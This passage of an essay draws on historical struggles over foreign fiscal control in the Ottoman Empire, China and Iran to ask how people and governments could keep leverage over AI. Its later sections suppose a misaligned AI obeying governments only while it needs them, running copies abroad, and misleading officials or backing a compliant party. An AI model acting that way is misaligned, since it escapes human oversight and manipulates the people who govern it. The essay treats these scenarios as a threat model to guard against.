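The company fought back with armed guards called kolcus. It employed 3,617 of them in 1887–88 and 6,701 in 1897–98. That year they seized about 314,000 kilograms of tobacco, the most in any year for which Birdal gives figures, but this was only about 2.5 percent of the amount smugglers had sold in 1890. People held the guards responsible for more than 20,000 deaths. Even if that number is only roughly right, the conflict amounted to a small war lasting decades.

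The guards got little help from anyone. The sultan did not want to be associated with them, and many smugglers were soldiers whose pay came late. In 1893 courts in Samsun dropped more than 100 complaints against smugglers without examining them. The guards could not search a house unless the village headman or the imam was present, so both men would hide while the household moved the tobacco. The government and the company also disagreed about who counted as a smuggler. According to the thesis on the Black Sea region, the government meant professional traders who sold tobacco illegally, while the company also included unlicensed growers and people who cut tobacco at home.

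The Régie had tried to buy the government's cooperation with a share of its profits, but until 1900 that share averaged only about 18,000 liras a year. In 1895 the government decided to disarm the guards, and the following year it gave their job to the army.

Yet the company survived the smuggling. It lost about 365,000 liras in its first three years, partly because a trade agreement between Greece and Egypt cost it valuable export duties. But in 1890–91, when smugglers probably still had most of the market, it made about 220,000 liras after its payment to the Administration. Its prices were high enough that it could survive on a third of the market. The guards cost only about 8 percent of its sales revenue that year.

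The Régie's worst year after that was 1897–98, when profits fell to 64,000 liras while the government was preoccupied with the aftermath of the Armenian revolts and massacres. The company then recovered, largely because foreign demand for Turkish tobacco grew. In 1902–3 exporters were paying growers around 50 percent more than the Régie did, so growers could get a good price legally and smugglers had less to sell. After the revolution of 1908, a new Ottoman government also began to act against the smugglers, and the company's profits reached almost 700,000 liras in 1910–11.

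From 1884 to 1914 the Administration received an average of 762,000 liras a year from the company, hardly more than the 750,000 it had collected from the monopoly in 1882–83. Birdal notes that the Administration's other revenues grew significantly more over the same period. Smuggling probably cost the bondholders most of the growth they had hoped for without much reducing their original income. The monopoly lasted until the Turkish Republic terminated the contract in 1925. Professional smugglers may not have been eager for it to end, since they made their living by undercutting its prices.

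### States that do not need taxpayers

The shah and the Régie both wanted the money that people were withholding from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if governments stopped needing that money. They argue that states and economies serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and because neither can function without human labor and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

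If AI did most of the work, citizens could lose political influence even if no AI plotted against them. A government would get most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits rather than on wages, so it would have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented. People could still vote, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the proceeds on influencing politicians and public opinion to obtain laws that made it easier to replace more. AI might also give governments more influence over what citizens believed, which would make it harder for citizens to organize. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal states have so far collapsed eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they relied on people. This limit might not apply to a state that ran on AI.

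A simple formula shows how far taxes on work could shrink. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take it from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The most that a government can raise from labor, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1 and capital receives 40 percent of income, which is roughly its share in the United States, the limit is 0.6/1.6, or about 38 percent of GDP. If capital receives 90 percent, the limit falls to about 9 percent. A nationwide refusal to pay income tax would be a catastrophe for the first government and a manageable problem for the second, provided it could tax capital instead.

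Oil-rich states are the closest test we have of the argument, since many of them live mainly on oil revenue. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most people in such countries live in abject poverty because their rulers have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and have long provided citizens with public jobs, health care and cheap fuel. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, though it did not grant an elected national parliament. It needed to keep its citizens from revolting even though it did not need their taxes.

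Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found in 2001 that it did, even after allowing for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many of these countries had been authoritarian before they found any oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping most of the revenue. If they are right, AI profits would free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government collected a large part of those profits.

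The evidence that taxation leads to representation is also mixed. In 2004 Ross found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got in return, but not when taxes took more of people's income. Michael Herb concluded in 2005 that relying on oil revenue had no consistent effect on democracy after accounting for how poor the same countries would have been without oil. Kuwait relied on oil for decades while electing an outspoken parliament, although the emir suspended the parliament in 2024.

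The evidence about how taxpayers behave is better. Jonathan Weigel studied a tax campaign in the Congolese city of Kananga, where the provincial government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods. In 2020 he reported that people in those neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an assessment of its work. Taxing people therefore seems to make them demand more of a government, but we can't infer from this how often the government meets those demands.

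These findings make the argument of Kulveit and colleagues less certain, but oil states are a mild version of the kind of state they describe. Even a government with a great deal of oil needs human soldiers, police and officials, and workers to extract the oil. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against another shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, and cut the country's oil exports to almost nothing by the end of the year. He fled in January 1979. Oil workers had much more leverage over his government than taxpayers did. In a state that got its revenue from AI, people would have this kind of leverage only if they could still stop the AI from working, and perhaps no one could.

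### The token tax

Irwin and colleagues want governments to prepare for the loss of income from wages by taxing the use of AI. AI companies already charge customers by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A token tax would add a percentage to the bill. At 10 percent, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use, so a business that bought a chatbot from another business would not pay it.

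Governments would collect the tax where people used the model rather than where the company kept its computers, so countries without an AI industry would also get some revenue. The firms that rent out computing power would check the AI companies' figures. They would start by estimating token use from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system itself. People could still avoid the tax by running a model on their own computers, much the same problem the Régie had with tobacco behind stone walls. Irwin and colleagues leave this problem for future research.

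The proposed token tax is partly meant to prevent the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Irwin and colleagues urge governments to adopt it while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The tax would help pay for public services. But a government that replaced its income tax with a token tax would get its money from AI instead of from work, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Citizens would keep some leverage as long as they were the ones buying the tokens, because the government would lose revenue if they stopped.

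That leverage would fade if AI systems became the main buyers. Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages of an AI economy. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI does most of both. Irwin and colleagues design their tax only for the first stage, since they consider the second an extreme forecast. In the second stage, a tax on human consumption would miss most economic activity, and a government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

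### Refusing to pay an AI

An AI that had acquired housing, power stations and telephone networks could get part of its income from rents and bills. If it held government bonds, it would also receive some tax money as interest. People could weaken such an AI by refusing to pay their rent, bills and taxes, as long as it needed the money to buy things it could not make or take.

People who refused to pay an AI would find it harder than the Ottoman smugglers did. Farmers around Samsun had their own fields, so they could grow tobacco without the permission of the Régie, the tobacco monopoly, while a family that stopped paying an AI for electricity would need its own solar panels. The smugglers also had the sympathy of judges, soldiers and village headmen. An AI that read the meters and cut off the power itself would not have to rely on people who might ignore violations. The Régie spent 8 percent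 of its sales revenue on guards and still lost most of the market, but automated enforcement could be cheaper and harder to evade.

An AI that lived on its own production would collect nothing from people, so they would have no payment to refuse. More likely, the AI would pay taxes that supported them, and it could then refuse to pay, as the Sichuan landowners did. Irwin and colleagues note that large companies already move profits to countries with low taxes. A government that got nine-tenths of its revenue from a few AI systems could hardly afford to lose them. It could send the police, as the emperor's officials could send soldiers to Chengdu, unless the police had also come to depend on the AI.

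## Nationalist movements and governments

Taxpayers in Sichuan helped bring down a government that borrowed from foreign banks, but its successor borrowed more. To end foreign control, a movement also had to decide which taxes officials collected afterwards, which treaties they honored and which courts they sent foreigners to. If outsiders ruled through local collaborators, as Ronald Robinson argued, their most useful collaborator was the government, and a movement that captured it could redirect all the others. A new finance minister can change what thousands of customs clerks do by sending them a circular, while boycott organizers have to persuade each shopper separately.

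A foreign power can respond by removing the minister or the whole government, as foreign powers did in Iran in 1911 and 1953. In China in 1928, they negotiated instead.

### How China recovered its tariff

The treaties that held China's import duties to about 5 percent each entitled the foreign signatory to the best terms that any other country enjoyed. If Britain agreed to pay 15 percent on cotton cloth while Japan still paid 5, British merchants could claim the lower rate, so in effect every treaty power had a veto over higher duties.

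Canton ignored this veto in October 1926, when it called off the Hong Kong boycott and announced taxes of 2.5 percent on ordinary imports, 5 percent on luxuries and 2.5 percent on exports. Sir Francis Aglen, the Briton who ran the customs service, thought that without every power's approval, such duties could be imposed only by force. According to *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China*, Canton then set up its own corps of inspectors to collect them. The powers gave way on condition that the customs service did the collecting, and Canton disbanded its inspectors. John Pratt of the British Foreign Office explained that paying seemed to be the only way to end the boycott, and that the price was "not too heavy".

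British defense planners had already concluded that the empire could not mount a large offensive in China alone. In September 1926 Britain asked the United States to help seize the Canton strikers' boats, but Secretary of State Frank Kellogg declined. The boycott targeted only Britain, so other countries had a good reason to stay out. That December Britain proposed that the powers accept China's right to set its own tariff once China had drawn one up.

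The rival government in Beijing also wanted the extra money, and it dismissed Aglen in February 1927 after he resisted collecting it. Sir Miles Lampson, the British minister in China, rallied the other diplomats to protest, without success. In the old days, he wrote, one "could have thumped the table, mobilized the fleet". Foreign warships did shell Nanjing in March, after Kuomintang soldiers attacked foreigners there and killed several. Within weeks the Kuomintang had made the city its capital.

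By June 1928 the Kuomintang also held Beijing, and the foreign powers had a single government to deal with. In *The Secretary of State to President Coolidge*, a July 1928 letter that the U.S. State Department later published, Kellogg wrote that "tariff control of China is doomed". He had promised in January 1927 to negotiate with anyone who could speak for China, and American newspapers were now pressing him to do so. He did not think the United States could lose by keeping the promise, as long as China treated American goods as well as everyone else's. He also hoped that an agreement would strengthen the new government.

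The United States and China signed the *Treaty Regulating Tariff Relations* (1928) on July 25. It annulled every earlier provision on Chinese duties and recognized "complete national tariff autonomy", on condition that neither country discriminated against the other. Because of that condition, the United States had given up very little until the remaining powers signed too. Britain did so on December 20. The American treaty was to take effect in January 1929 if both countries had ratified it by then, and otherwise four months after they exchanged ratifications. They exchanged them on February 20, but China had already introduced its new tariff on February 1, with rates from about 7 to 27 percent. The rates largely followed a schedule that the powers' own delegates had drawn up at a conference in Beijing in 1926, which made it awkward for the powers to object.

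Japan let the new tariff go ahead but withheld formal recognition for another year, and it gained a temporary freeze on some Chinese duties in return. Its foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, told parliament in April 1930 that Japan could not be indifferent to frequent changes in Chinese duties. In the speech, printed in the Hongkong Telegraph as *Japan's Foreign Policy*, he said that China and Japan would each hold their duties on certain goods steady for a fixed period. *Sino-Foreign Treaties* dates the agreement to May 6, 1930, and it took effect ten days later. When the fixed period for Japanese cotton goods ran out in 1933, China raised the duties on them.

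The customs revenue, which *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone* gives in millions of Chinese dollars, rose immediately:

| Year | Import duties | All customs revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 72 | 128 |
| 1929 | 167 | 238 |
| 1930 | 212 | 281 |
| 1931 | 315 | 385 |
| 1932 | 236 | 312 |

Part of this increase came from the fall in China's silver currency, which lost about half its value against gold between 1928 and 1931. Revenue in 1931 was three times its 1928 level measured in silver, but only about 50 percent higher measured in gold. But silver fell by less than a tenth in the first year, when revenue rose by 86 percent, so the new tariff must account for most of that jump.

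Foreign lenders had little reason to complain about a higher tariff, because customs revenue secured their loans and the increase made repayment more likely. Foreign exporters lost money, but even they preferred higher duties to another boycott. China had regained the right to set its own tariffs, but it had already committed most of the money. The Kuomintang went on servicing the debt, which took between 24 and 35 percent of its spending, and the army took more than 40 percent.

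### The foreigners who stayed

The Kuomintang did not expel the customs service's foreign staff. It made them answer to a different employer.

Aglen had chosen another Briton, Arthur Edwardes, to succeed him, and Lampson supported the choice. The Kuomintang preferred Frederick Maze, the customs commissioner in Shanghai, who was also British but had shown that he could work with it. In October 1928 the government recognized Edwardes as acting head of the service, but it kept the power to appoint his commissioners and forbade him to punish Maze. Edwardes asked for authority to send Maze on leave and then into retirement, did not get it, and resigned at the end of the year. By then the British Foreign Office had backed away from supporting him, partly to avoid endangering the tariff negotiations.

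Maze took an oath of loyalty to the Kuomintang as well as to the Chinese people. Shanghai's leading British newspaper called the oath humiliating, and the foreign community there shunned him. But Maze promoted more Chinese officials, resumed hiring foreigners, which Edwardes had suspended, and kept the money coming in. A year later even Lampson admitted that the service was in better condition than he had dared to hope.

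The government could have appointed a Chinese head at once. It probably held back because the customs was its largest source of revenue and the security for its loans, and a sudden change might have disrupted both. It could wait because Maze knew that the Kuomintang could replace him and that Britain was unlikely to send a fleet to stop it.

The right to set a tariff did not guarantee that people would pay it. Higher duties made smuggling from Hong Kong more profitable, and smugglers on at least one junk fired on a customs launch. In 1929 Maze asked Hong Kong to let customs boats patrol its waters. In return, Hong Kong wanted its ships to be allowed to trade at Chinese ports closed to foreigners, and the talks deadlocked.

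The same government did much worse against Japan. After the Japanese army occupied Manchuria, the puppet state it set up there seized the region's customs houses in 1932. China's customs revenue fell by 19 percent that year, though the world depression also contributed. The Nanjing government had the same officials, tariff and public support as before, but it now faced an opponent that preferred occupying territory to negotiating.

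### The Shuster affair

Iran's second parliament came closer than any earlier Iranian government to running the country's finances on its own. In 1911 it hired an American, W. Morgan Shuster, as treasurer-general. He set out to centralize tax collection, and by December he had a treasury police force of 1,100 men under four American officers. If he had succeeded, Iran would have needed Russian and British loans less.

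Russia objected to Shuster almost from the start. That autumn his men seized estates belonging to a brother of the deposed shah, Mohammad Ali, who had recently invaded the country to get his throne back. Russia claimed that Shuster's men had insulted its consular officers and demanded an apology. Britain advised Iran to apologize, and Iran's foreign minister did so on November 24. According to Shuster, whose book about the affair is openly partisan, the Russian minister accepted the apology and then announced that another ultimatum was coming.

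Russia gave Iran an ultimatum on November 29, with 48 hours to reply. Iran had to dismiss Shuster, its American treasurer, hire no more foreigners without Russian and British consent, and pay for the Russian troops already on its soil. If it refused, the troops would advance and Iran would owe more. Grey, the British foreign secretary, supported the demands except perhaps for the payment, which he feared would leave Iran too poor to police the trade route in the south. Britain wanted Russia as a partner against Germany and was unwilling to quarrel with it over Shuster.

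Iran's cabinet decided to accept the ultimatum. On December 1, shortly before the deadline, it asked parliament to agree, but the deputies who voted rejected the ultimatum unanimously. Clerics called for a boycott of Russian and British goods. Passengers abandoned Tehran's trams for a day because they thought Russians owned them, although the owners were Belgian. In the south, British Indian troops at Shiraz had trouble buying food. Clerics declared the notes of the British-owned Imperial Bank unclean, and people exchanged 20,000 tomans' worth of them for coins each day.

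The boycott did not stop the Russian army, because Russia did not depend on Iranian customers. Iran took only about 4 percent of Russia's exports in 1913, while Russia bought most of Iran's exports. Russia's main interest in northern Iran was strategic, and it could protect that interest better with troops than through trade.

Some deputies looked for a third party who could put pressure on Russia. They asked Shuster to draft a law granting a railway concession and to fill in the name of some American capitalist, hoping this would give the United States a stake in defending Iran. He refused. Others wanted to fight. By his figures they could have fielded about 6,400 men, and he thought this force could hold the mountain passes into Tehran for the winter. But he told them that 50,000 Russian troops would arrive when the snow melted, and they gave up the idea.

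In the end Russia did not need parliament's agreement. The regent, who governed for the child shah, handed the decision to a commission, which accepted the terms and dismissed Shuster, as the Iranian historical institute IICHS recounts in *Morgan Shuster*. On December 24 the government closed parliament, which stayed closed until 1914. Keeping it closed did not break the election law, which, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Constitutional Revolution*, set two-year terms but did not oblige the government to hold elections or reconvene the deputies.

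The nationalists had won over the parliament and much of the public, but the regent and the cabinet could still agree to terms on Iran's behalf. The Kuomintang in 1928 had no one else in office who might sign what it refused to sign. The powers it faced had also already decided against a large war, whereas Iran faced Russia, which had thousands of soldiers two or three days' ride from Iran's capital.

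### The end of Iran's capitulations

Iran did better under a dictator, Reza Khan, an army officer who took part in a coup in 1921 and made himself shah in 1925–26. He built a national army, defeated rebellious tribes and regional leaders, and controlled elections to parliament. In May 1927 his government gave foreign powers a year's notice that it would end the capitulations, under which consuls rather than Iranian judges tried many cases involving foreigners.

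The powers had always defended this arrangement by arguing that Iranian courts were unfit to try their citizens. Ali-Akbar Davar, the justice minister, set out to remove the excuse. He closed the existing courts in early 1927, reopened them with new staff and had jurists draft a civil code based partly on French law. Parliament passed the first part in May 1928, just before the deadline. That month Britain signed a treaty recognizing Iran's right to set its own tariff and accepted the end of the consular courts. In return, Iran promised that foreigners would appear before secular rather than religious judges and have certain protections if arrested.

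Unlike in 1911, Britain would have been defending an arrangement that was disappearing, since Soviet Russia had given up its own legal privileges in 1921 and Turkey had abolished its capitulations in 1923. Iran also now had judges, police and tax collectors who took orders from one government. With its new courts, Iran could for the first time offer Britain an acceptable replacement for the old ones.

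Iranians lost their own freedom in the process, because a government strong enough to refuse Britain could also refuse them. Foreigners who got into trouble with the new courts could at least complain to an embassy, which Iranians could not do. Even Davar fell out of favor with the shah, and he killed himself in 1937.

Reza Shah had far less success with oil. He cancelled the British company's concession in 1932 but in 1933 accepted a revised one that ran until 1993. Although Iran could staff a courtroom within a year, it could not yet run an oil industry or sell the oil abroad without the company.

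### Iran's oil and the embargo

The British government owned a majority of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which in 1950 paid Iran about £16 million and paid Britain about £50 million in taxes. The company's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. In March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the oil industry, and in April Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign for nationalization, became prime minister.

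The company withdrew its British staff by October. Iranian engineers kept part of the refinery running, enough to supply the country, but Iran struggled to sell oil abroad. A handful of Western companies controlled most of the world's tankers and filling stations, and they refused to handle Iranian oil while Anglo-Iranian claimed to own it. Anglo-Iranian sued others who tried to buy it. In 1952 the British authorities in Aden detained a tanker, the *Rose Mary*, and a court there awarded its cargo to the company. Courts in Italy and Japan later sided with buyers, but the sales were far too small to replace what Iran had lost.

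Britain could wait because it found other oil. Iran had produced about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950. By 1953 Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia together were producing about 1.2 million barrels a day more than in 1950. Anglo-Iranian owned half of the company that operated in Kuwait, so it made up much of its loss. The refinery was harder to replace, and Britain had to spend scarce dollars on fuel for a while. Iran's neighbors gained customers from the embargo. If Iran had been able to bring them into the dispute, the embargo might have hurt Britain more than Iran.

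Britain also drew up plans to seize Abadan in 1951, but dropped them largely because President Truman opposed an invasion. It then turned to Iranians who might govern differently. In August 1953, after a first attempt failed, the CIA and British intelligence helped army officers, politicians and hired crowds overthrow Mosaddegh. Historians still disagree about how much the foreign agencies contributed, because Mosaddegh had also lost several of his most important Iranian allies. In 1954 the new government signed an agreement with a consortium of Western companies in which Anglo-Iranian held a 40 percent share. Iran kept formal ownership of the oil and received half the profits, more than before nationalization, but the companies decided how much to produce and where to sell it.

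Mosaddegh's government ran Iran without oil exports for more than two years, collecting other taxes and cutting imports. It failed because it was withholding oil, which Britain could buy elsewhere, and because Britain could still find Iranians willing to take over the government. In China, the treaty powers had no substitute for the Chinese market, and by 1928 they had no rival governments left to support.

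### Who must still say yes to AI

A company that wants to build an AI data center in the United States in 2026 needs permission from many people. A county board may have to rezone the land. A utility has to connect the site to the grid, sometimes with the approval of a state commission, and environmental officials have to permit the generators. If the neighbors sue, a judge has to rule on the case. An AI system that wanted to expand its own computing power would currently need the same permissions, or people to apply for them on its behalf.

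Local people have learned to withhold cooperation from data center projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the American security firm 10a Labs that tracks local opposition, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents had helped to block or delay between late March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion worth in roughly the ten months before. The news site Heatmap found that developers canceled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The canceled projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear reactors.

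These figures probably make the opposition look stronger than it is. Data Center Watch counts a project delayed by six months the same as one that never goes ahead, and developers often propose more sites than they intend to use. Heatmap was tracking about 770 planned data centers, so 25 cancellations are about 3 percent. Most opponents were worried about electricity bills, water, noise or farmland, and few were trying to stop AI. A developer can sometimes satisfy them with a quieter cooling system or a payment to the town.

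A government's refusal can also fail because the developer can do without what the government withholds. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center known as Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and changed the cooling system so that it would not need the city's water. In December state regulators approved the project's electricity contract.

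A state or national government is harder for developers to avoid, but it may side with them. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted for the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and offer them federal land. A town or legislature can refuse, but someone else may have the authority to agree, as happened with the Iranian parliament in 1911.

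### Government power over AI companies in 2026

National governments can restrict AI models directly, which goes much further than delaying construction. In June 2026 a presidential order asked AI companies to let the US government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly created no license requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of American technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

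The government used a law written for another purpose to take a leading company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, without needing a boycott or a strike. Anthropic complied because its staff, bank accounts and most of its customers were within reach of American courts, and because it wanted to keep doing business in the country. The treaty powers in China similarly accepted worse terms to keep trading.

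Anthropic's earlier dispute with the military shows how much the government's power depends on having another supplier, a role OpenAI stepped in to fill. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with six months for the Defense Department, which already relied on them, to switch. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge suspended much of the government's action, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend a separate restriction on military contracts.

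The Defense Department could cut off one AI company because it could turn to another. If every available system had the same misaligned goals, changing suppliers would not help, and the department would have to use people for the work again. The department gave itself six months to replace one AI with another. Replacing AI with people would take much longer if those people had left or had never learned the job.

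These cases also involve companies, whose managers can go to prison and whose shareholders can lose money. A misaligned AI might obey an official order while it needed the government's goodwill, and stop obeying once it didn't. If it had copies running in several countries, it could comply in one and continue in another whose government was willing to host it.

### When AI does the government's work

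The Kuomintang could make Maze take an oath because it had Chinese officials trained to do the customs service's work. In 1951 Iran had enough engineers to keep part of a refinery running but not enough tankers or buyers to export the refinery's products. A government that defies an AI will need people who can do the work the AI has been doing, including tax collection, which funds their salaries.

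Suppose a tax office once employed 10,000 people and now employs 500, who supervise an AI that checks returns, sends out bills and detects fraud. If the government turned off the AI, the staff could handle 5 percent of the returns, assuming they worked as fast as their predecessors. The government might rehire some former staff, but after ten years many would have retired, and nobody would have trained their successors. Meanwhile it would have to pay its police, soldiers and pensioners out of whatever the 500 could collect. In Mohseni's bargaining model, a government in this position has a very poor disagreement point, the outcome it gets if bargaining fails, so the AI could demand a great deal before the government would do better to refuse.

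The government might not even try to refuse. Officials who used AI to summarize reports, draft laws and estimate the effects of policies would see their choices largely as the AI presented them. They might still sign every permit, as the sultan's ministers signed the decrees that assigned taxes to the Ottoman bondholders, but they would have trouble judging the consequences of refusing, and an AI that wanted a permit could exaggerate the harm.

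Governments can keep some of their ability to refuse to cooperate with AI by retaining enough trained staff to run essential services slowly, using AI systems from several developers, and practicing working without any of them. These measures cost money every year and would look wasteful for as long as the AI behaved well. The Chinese customs officials did useful work while they trained, but a clerk who can do only a twentieth of what an AI does will seem expensive to a finance ministry.

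Even a government that could manage without AI could be replaced, as Mosaddegh's was, by one more willing to cooperate. An AI that controlled large assets could offer jobs, money or public services to a rival party that promised to work with it. Voters who would suffer if the tax office and the electricity grid stopped working might well choose that party, and the AI would then have a cooperative government without having forced anyone.

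## War

The Ottoman government cancelled the capitulations by letter in 1914, but the Allies restored them after it lost the First World War. The Turkish nationalists who replaced that government fought another war, and in 1923 the Allies gave up the capitulations for good.

Boycotts, strikes and tax refusal work only against someone who needs what people are refusing to supply. War can also work against an enemy who has no use for the local population, because an army can inflict losses on them. But the enemy needs an army too. In 1922 Britain could have done without the labor and trade of the people of Anatolia, but it could not fight them without the support of its own soldiers and voters, few of whom wanted another war.

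### The cancellation of 1914

On September 9, 1914, about five weeks after the great powers of Europe went to war, the Ottoman government told foreign embassies that the capitulations would end on October 1. *From Law to Force* (Genell, 2026) describes parades across the empire and newspapers from Istanbul to Cairo celebrating "independence". In *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador* (1914), the US State Department replied that the Ottomans had no right to cancel the agreements on their own. Even Germany, which had signed a secret alliance with the Ottomans on August 2, protested.

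Nobody did more than protest. On October 1 the American ambassador, Morgenthau (1914), reported in *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State* that the Ottomans had closed the foreign post offices and raised customs duties "without any incident". Only months earlier, Britain and Germany had been blocking an increase in the duties. Now they were at war with each other, and both cared more about whether the Ottomans would join, which Germany wanted and Britain opposed, than about customs duties. The courts changed more slowly. When officials in Aleppo threatened to jail an American for something he had done in April, the justice minister promised Morgenthau to stop the case.

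The Ottomans entered the war on Germany's side that autumn. According to *Turkey's External Public Debt History* (Lynch, 1949), a World Bank staff study, they also stopped all payments on their foreign debt, of which investors in France held 62 percent and investors in Germany 29 percent. In 1916 the government introduced a customs tariff that it had drawn up itself.

This freedom lasted only while the powers were busy. The Ottomans signed an armistice in October 1918, and Allied troops occupied Istanbul. *Kapitülasyonların kaldırılması*, a Turkish thesis on the cancellation, describes how the capitulations then came back into force before any peace treaty was signed. The Treaty of Sèvres confirmed this in August 1920 and extended the privileges to Allied countries that had never had them. It also created a financial commission of British, French and Italian members, who would approve the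 budget before parliament saw it and decide whether the government could borrow. The commission would have supervised all of the government's finances, whereas the prewar bondholders' administration had controlled only the revenues assigned to it.

### The war of 1919–22

The sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, but a rival nationalist government in Ankara, led by the general Mustafa Kemal (later Atatürk), rejected it. The Allies might have ignored the Ankara government if it had not had an army.

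The Turkish nationalists fought Armenia in the east, France in the south and Greece in the west. Soviet Russia gave them money and weapons. Greece was their main opponent. Its troops had landed at İzmir in May 1919 with the approval of British, French and American leaders, and later advanced far into Anatolia. Britain supported Greece but left nearly all the fighting to it.

France made peace with Ankara in October 1921 and withdrew from southern Anatolia. Most of the bondholders lived in France, so it seemed to have the strongest financial reason to stay. But the occupation was expensive, and bondholders could expect very little from a country that was still at war. Italy pulled out too. In August 1922 the Turkish army broke through the Greek lines, and on September 9 it retook İzmir.

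By then, the people of Anatolia had been through a decade of war. 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Economies (Turkey)* puts the 1914 population of what is now Turkey at 16.5 million, and the fall in its Muslim population by the end of the war at 2 million. The Armenian population fell from 1.5 million to 100,000, mainly because the Ottoman government had deported and massacred Armenians in a genocide that began in 1915. About 1.2 million Greek Orthodox people left the country, many fleeing the advancing Turkish army and others under a compulsory population exchange. Most of the deaths came before 1919, so they did not result from the fight against Greece. Still, no boycott or strike against foreign control did its participants harm comparable to what this war did to the people living in Anatolia.

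### The Chanak crisis

After the Greek defeat, only a neutral zone held by Allied troops stood between Kemal's army and Istanbul. The most exposed British position was at Chanak (Çanakkale), a town on the Asian side of the Dardanelles. Britain and its dominions had lost tens of thousands of men at this strait in the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. The dominions were the self-governing countries of the British Empire, such as Canada and Australia.

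On September 15, 1922, the British cabinet decided to hold its positions. The next day several ministers issued a statement that threatened war and appealed to the dominions for troops. Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, answered that the Canadian parliament would have to decide, and most of its members opposed sending troops. New Zealand and Newfoundland offered a battalion each. France's prime minister ordered the French soldiers at Chanak to leave. In Britain the Daily Mail told the government to stop the new war, and most members of the Conservative Party, on which Prime Minister David Lloyd George's coalition depended, opposed him.

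The Allies had about 51,000 soldiers in the area, and the Turks had about 28,000. But nearly half of the Allied soldiers were French or Italian, and without them Britain had about 27,000.

On September 23 the cabinet agreed that Turkey should have Eastern Thrace, the territory on the European side of the straits that Greece was occupying. Some ministers still wanted to fight. Later that month the cabinet told the local commander, Sir Charles Harington, to deliver an ultimatum, but he held it back because he expected to reach a settlement. The two sides agreed to an armistice on October 11, reportedly two hours before a planned British attack. Eight days later the Conservatives voted to leave the coalition, and Lloyd George resigned.

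Greek soldiers at first fought in place of British ones, so the British government could pursue its policy in Anatolia without asking its own people to die for it. The Turks had nothing to withhold from the British cabinet, but their army defeated the Greeks. The cabinet then had to take into account the views of Canadian members of parliament, Conservative politicians and British soldiers, who could withhold their cooperation.

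Chanak is in one way better evidence than the Vietnam War that a government's dependence on its own people can restrain it, because nobody died there and the British public refused in advance. Public reluctance did not fully restrain the cabinet, which kept its troops at Chanak and came close to attacking. But it conceded Eastern Thrace just a week after appealing for troops. Kemal also made backing down easy by ordering his soldiers to avoid incidents and agreeing to negotiate.

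When Russia gave Iran an ultimatum in 1911, Iran had about 6,400 men. There was no comparable reluctance in Russia, where the tsar's government did not have to worry much about voters.

### What Lausanne ended and what it left

Peace talks opened in Lausanne, Switzerland, in November 1922 and ended with a treaty on July 24, 1923. Article 28 abolished the capitulations. Foreigners in Turkey would now appear before Turkish judges, although Turkey agreed to employ four European legal advisers for five years.

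Turkey did not gain control of its tariff immediately. According to the Turkish Embassy in Rome's text, the *Commercial Convention* signed with the treaty required duties on the signatories' goods to follow the Ottoman tariff of 1916. Those duties were in paper money, which had since lost most of its value, so the convention multiplied them by 5, 9 or 12, depending on the goods. An importer who would have paid 10 piastres in 1916 might now pay 120. If the currency rose or fell by more than 30 percent, the multipliers changed with it. This protected Turkey's revenue from inflation but stopped the government from using duties to protect its industries.

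The restriction lasted five years from 1924, when the treaty came into force. Britain and France had wanted twenty years, according to *The Political Economy of the 1929 Tariff* (2023). Turkey introduced its own tariff in October 1929, as soon as it could. Pamuk (2000), in *Turkey's Response to the Great Depression in Comparative Perspective, 1929-1939*, reports that average duties rose from 13 to 46 percent. The rate had been 11 percent before 1914, so the republic's early duties were only slightly higher than the empire's.

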